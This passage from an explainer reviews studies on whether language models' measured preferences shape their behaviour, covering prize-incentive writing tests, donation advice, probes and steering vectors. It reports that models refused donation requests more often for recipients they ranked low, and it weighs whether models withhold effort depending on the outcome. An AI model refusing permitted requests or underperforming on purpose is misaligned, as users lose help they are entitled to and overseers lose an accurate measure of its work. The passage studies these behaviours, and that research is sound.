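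Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other parts of the prompt could change the quality of the work. In one comparison, both prompts promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but one added a plea about the importance of the competition and of performing well. In another, one prompt described the model as "world-class" at the task and the other as "skilled". A third compared a harmful cause with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the first-named side won, excluding ties.

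| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

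The 51.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average advantage from a preferred outcome is small. The advantage wasn't statistically significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort worked in 25 of them. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes were ties, which also suggests that the entries differed little.

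The plea for effort also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so some of the 76.8% may reflect length more than quality. In a separate check on programming problems, where tests decide whether an answer is correct, the models solved 57.7% for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive.

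### Why a preference might not show up in the work

Suppose a model does have a utility function over these outcomes. Extra effort is worth making if

q · w · V > C,

where q is the probability that the sponsor will pay, w is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, V is how much better the funded outcome is than no funding, and C is what the effort costs the model.

If models have no reason to hold back effort, that would explain the result for lives saved, but not the results for the children's hospital. Such a model should do its best for any outcome with a positive V. Saving one cockroach ranks near the bottom of the animal list but is presumably better than saving none, so the model would work equally hard for the cockroach and for 60 people. It would also do its best for the hospital, yet most models did better work when given the plea for effort. Work done for high-ranked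 outcomes was also no better than work done for the hospital, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

The policies are another problem for this explanation. Most of the models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion at or near the bottom. If they thought it worse than no funding, V was negative, and a model acting on its utility should have written a worse entry to avoid winning. But the quality of entries didn't rise significantly with utility for policies or for any other type of outcome.

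If effort does reduce utility, a bigger difference in utility between the two sides should produce a bigger difference in quality. The win rate didn't rise steadily with the utility gap, although the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps and 49.6% in the tenth with the smallest. Across all comparisons, each extra unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. At the top of that interval, the largest gap in the data, 4.23 units, would turn even odds into a win rate of about 63%. A moderate effect at the extremes is therefore still possible, and a study that used only very large gaps could check for it.

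It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe the offer. A sponsor who will save 1,000 lives if a chatbot wins an essay competition isn't very plausible. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so the models evidently processed that part of the prompt. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and that training could make a model respond to a harmful phrase even if it didn't believe that anyone would pay. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help, although reasoning might also make them more sceptical.

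The prompts also told the models not to mention the sponsor and to focus only on the task. An obedient model might have taken this as an instruction to ignore the prize.

A more credible test would use a reward that the experimenter can deliver. Chat models have favourite kinds of task, so the prompt could promise one as the next task in the conversation if the current answer is good enough. If the experimenter kept that promise for several rounds, the model would have good evidence that the next offer was real.

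The null result is less of a problem for the character reading. Preference training may have selected an Assistant that, like a conscientious translator, does much the same work whether or not it likes the client. Such a character could have real preferences about the world without letting them affect the quality of a translation. The null result is what we would expect on the imitation reading, because a model can learn which outcomes people approve of without acquiring any motive to bring them about.

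The result counts against a broad version of the utility reading, in which the fitted rankings are goals that guide whatever the model does. It is weaker evidence about a narrow version, in which a dislike of inequality affects only how a model divides money, because none of the rewards involved fairness between players. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models and left out the most advanced ones available because of the cost.

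### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predict some behaviour. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and also ranked 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

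In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The correlation between the models' advice and their own preferences ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are very strong, but asking "Which should I donate to?" is close to asking "Which do you prefer?" again. A model that had learned which organisations people praise would favour the same ones in both answers. The prompt for choosing between two recipients also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues point out that this may have implicitly permitted the models to use their own preferences.

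Refusals are a better test because the user isn't asking the model to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons, calling the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-liked quarter of recipients and 96% to 99% of those involving the most-liked quarter. However, the low rankings may not cause the refusals, because a cautious model might both rank a controversial recipient low and avoid discussing it.

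Slama and colleagues then tested whether preferences affected the quality of unrelated work. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed the opposite pattern, but this met the study's significance threshold on only one of two sets of questions. The other two showed no clear relationship.

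The models also worked on harder tasks that required tools, including web research and hacking challenges. Preferences had no significant effect on any model in these tasks, but the tests used only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training for helpfulness may outweigh a model's preferences once it has a task to do, or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on other behaviour. The distinction matters because a suppressed preference could reappear in another setting, whereas a shallow association is less likely to become a goal. Repeating the experiment on versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training could help distinguish the two. If preferences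 affected accuracy more in the versions with less helpfulness training, suppression would be the better explanation.

The contrast between advice and accuracy also fits the results from the writing competition. Measured preferences predict what models say when a question calls for an evaluation, but they have little or no consistent effect on how well models do other work.

### Reading utilities from a network's activity

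A model could have an internal utility that affects only some of its behaviour, so we also need to look at the network itself. One common tool is a linear probe. When the network reads an outcome x, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h(x). The probe estimates utility as a weighted sum of those numbers,

û(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where the researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to match the model's known preferences.

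Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's fitted utility. The probes were more accurate in larger models and in later layers. In the largest models, they predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The network processed each outcome on its own, so the information was present even without another outcome for comparison. Mazeika and colleagues take these results as direct evidence that the models represent utilities internally.

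If a probe can predict the model's choices, that is good evidence that the network's activity contains information about which outcomes the model will prefer. But a model has to track good and bad news anyway to predict text, and because its preferences mostly agree with people's, a probe that detected this tracking would also predict its choices well.

Probes can also overfit. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, while each layer of a large model produces thousands of numbers. With that many weights, a probe could match almost any set of utilities for the outcomes it was trained on, so its accuracy is most informative on outcomes left out of its training. Larger models also give the probe more numbers, which might explain some of the improvement in accuracy with model size.

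Even an accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, so the next step is to change the network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Mazeika and colleagues suggest such methods for future work on controlling utilities.

### Pushing a model towards fairness or self-interest

Cook and colleagues did change the activity of several models as they played the dictator game. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. In one version the model was "a rationally optimizing agent", and in the other it was "a fair and equitable agent". Subtracting the network's activity on the fair prompt from its activity on the rational one gives a control vector,

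Δ = h(rational) − h(fair).

In a later run, the researchers added a multiple of this vector to the network's activity, changing h to h + sΔ. A positive s pushed the activity towards the rational prompt, and a negative s pushed it towards the fair one. They collected about 100 answers for each value of s.

Positive values moved the offers towards zero, and negative values moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, made more equal offers when the push towards fairness was extreme. All the prompt pairs came from the foreign-exchange version of the game, yet the vector also shifted offers considerably in the ordinary version, so its effect wasn't just a response to words about currencies. Cook and colleagues also report that steering in general worked better in simple one-off choices than in a longer job-search task, where behaviour was less consistent.

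This shows that something in the network that differs between the two prompts can make offers more equal or less equal, but not that the network normally uses the same thing to divide money. The word "selfish" in a prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's gifts by more than half, and adding the control vector may have much the same effect as adding such a word. In that case, the vector changes which character the model plays, or which kind of text it continues, rather than how much it values equality.

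The vector's meaning is also uncertain because the two prompts differ in more than one way. "Rationally optimizing" suggests self-interest, but it also suggests a textbook exercise with a correct answer. Pushing the model in that direction might make it greedier or make it treat the game as an exam question. Prompt pairs such as "You care only about your own money" and "You care about both players' money" would avoid some of this ambiguity.

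### A preference direction in Gemma

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* comes closer to finding a quantity that affects the model's choices. The researchers trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They then changed Gemma's choices by adding the direction its probe had found to the network's activity on the words describing one task and subtracting it on the words describing the other.

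Gemma chose the promoted task about 99% of the time at one extreme of steering and about 1% at the other, counting only runs in which it gave an answer. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so disrupting the network isn't enough to explain the result. The vector had a similar effect when one task was harmful and the other was harmless.

The vector raised or lowered the appeal of one option relative to another in the same prompt, as a change in utility should. This effect is more specific than a push of the whole network towards fairness. In the random-utility formula, a rise in choice probability from 1% to 99% means the utility gap between the options went from about −4.6λ to +4.6λ.

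However, the results don't entirely match that formula. Adding 1 to the utility of option A should have the same effect as subtracting 1 from the utility of option B, because only the gap between them matters. When the researchers steered just one of two harmless tasks, making it less attractive could control the choice completely, but making it more attractive had only a small effect. Perhaps most tasks already had about as much of this quantity as the network could respond to, or perhaps the vector marks tasks to avoid better than tasks to pursue.

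A preference can be easiest to read at one layer and have most effect at another. The probe generalised best at layer 32, but steering worked best at an earlier layer. The researchers also copied activity from one run into another and found that the marker at the end of the user's turn played an important part in the choice, mainly in the middle layers. The network may evaluate each task as it processes the words, then combine the results at that marker just before it answers.

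#### One direction for several characters

According to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, a probe trained on the helpful Assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also reports that the vector followed the model's preferences as the prompt changed them.

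The vector probably doesn't represent moral goodness. If it did, it should have predicted that the evil character would choose the tasks the Assistant likes. It seems closer to representing how much the current character wants something, which is roughly what we would expect on the character reading if characters share one mechanism for evaluating options. The network could still have an internal utility, but its contents would have to change with the character.

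The vector might also represent something that involves no evaluation, such as which option the model is about to name. It would still predict and control choices for every character. Steering worked when applied to the words describing the tasks, before the model began its answer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An experimenter could use the writing competition to check this by adding the vector to the words that describe the promised reward and seeing whether the model writes a better essay. If it did, the vector would affect motivation as well as choice. If essay quality stayed the same while the vector still controlled choices between tasks, the vector would look more like part of a mechanism for answering questions about preferences.

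### The idea of fairness and a taste for it

A network needs some representation of fairness to summarise a court case or explain a tax. Strengthening that representation might make the model more likely to generate text about equal shares, and so to offer half, even if it had no utility function. An experimenter who saw the offers move towards half could easily mistake the model's representation of fairness for a preference for it.

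A model with a taste for equality should still accept an unequal split for enough money. Suppose it can take $50 for each player, or $80 for itself and $20 for the other player. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, it is indifferent if its guilt parameter is 0.5, because 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 50. The experimenter could find the steering strength at which the model chose each option half the time, then keep that strength and offer $40 each, or $70 for the model and $50 for the other player. The function gives the unequal option a value of 70 − 0.5 × 20 = 60, so the model should usually take it. A model that steering had merely primed with the idea of fairness would probably still favour $40 each, because that is the equal option.

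We could also ask the steered model to predict what somebody else would do. If the vector changed only the model's own preference for equality, the model should still predict that a known miser will keep everything. If the vector strengthened the idea of fairness in general, the model might predict that the miser will give some away. This test needs some care, because people also tend to assume that others share their preferences.

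Finally, the experimenter should remove the quantity as well as add it, because adding a large amount can make a network use a pathway that plays no part in its normal behaviour. If deleting the direction made the default even split disappear, while the model could still do arithmetic and explain the rules, that would be better evidence that the split normally depends on that direction. The experimenter should also check that the model can still say what a fair split would be, because otherwise the deletion has removed its concept of fairness as well as its preference for it.

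### Training a known utility into a model

All these tests would be easier to interpret if we could try them on a model whose preferences we already knew, and fine-tuning offers a way to make one. Cook and colleagues mention work by Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), who studied GPT-4o in the ultimatum game and tried to shape its behaviour by fine-tuning models on choices generated from explicit utility functions. Buchanan and Foster did something similar for risk, and their model's choices closely matched the target.

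How far such training carries over depends on what the examples have in common. Suppose the target is a Fehr–Schmidt function with a guilt of 0.6, and the dictator has $100. For every dollar she gives, the other player receives m dollars. As long as she is ahead, giving x dollars has a utility of

100 − x − 0.6 · [100 − (1 + m) · x] = 40 + (0.6m − 0.4) · x.

If m is 1, utility rises with x until the shares are equal, so she gives $50. If m is 3, it rises until she has given $25, which leaves each player with $75. If m is 0.5, utility falls as x rises, and she gives nothing. (This assumes that she doesn't enjoy being behind.)

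If every training example has m = 1, the right answer is always half. A model could match the examples by learning "give half", but it would then give $50 when it should give $25 or nothing. Training on several values of m would make that shortcut fail, but the model might still learn a formula for dictator games without applying the same preference in a trust game or a negotiation. Showing that training had produced something closer to a utility would require the model to apply the same preference at new exchange rates, then in new games, and finally in tasks where nobody mentions dividing money.

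Mazeika and colleagues used a simulated citizen assembly to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results are the clearest on whether such training carries over. It carried over to new questions in the same format, but in open questions the model named its highest-utility option less often than before. Mazeika and colleagues describe the model's use of its utilities as "mostly preserved", and they also saw less political bias after the training. Still, the training seems to have changed the model's forced choices without tying them more closely to its other answers.

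A model like this could serve as a control in the writing competition. Researchers could train it on choices from a known utility function, then offer it outcomes that the function ranks high or low as rewards for essays. If the essays were equally good, we would know that a model can learn a utility maximiser's choices without gaining an incentive to act on them. If the high-ranked rewards produced better essays, we would know that the test can detect such an incentive, and the 51.2% from ordinary chat models would be stronger evidence that they have none.
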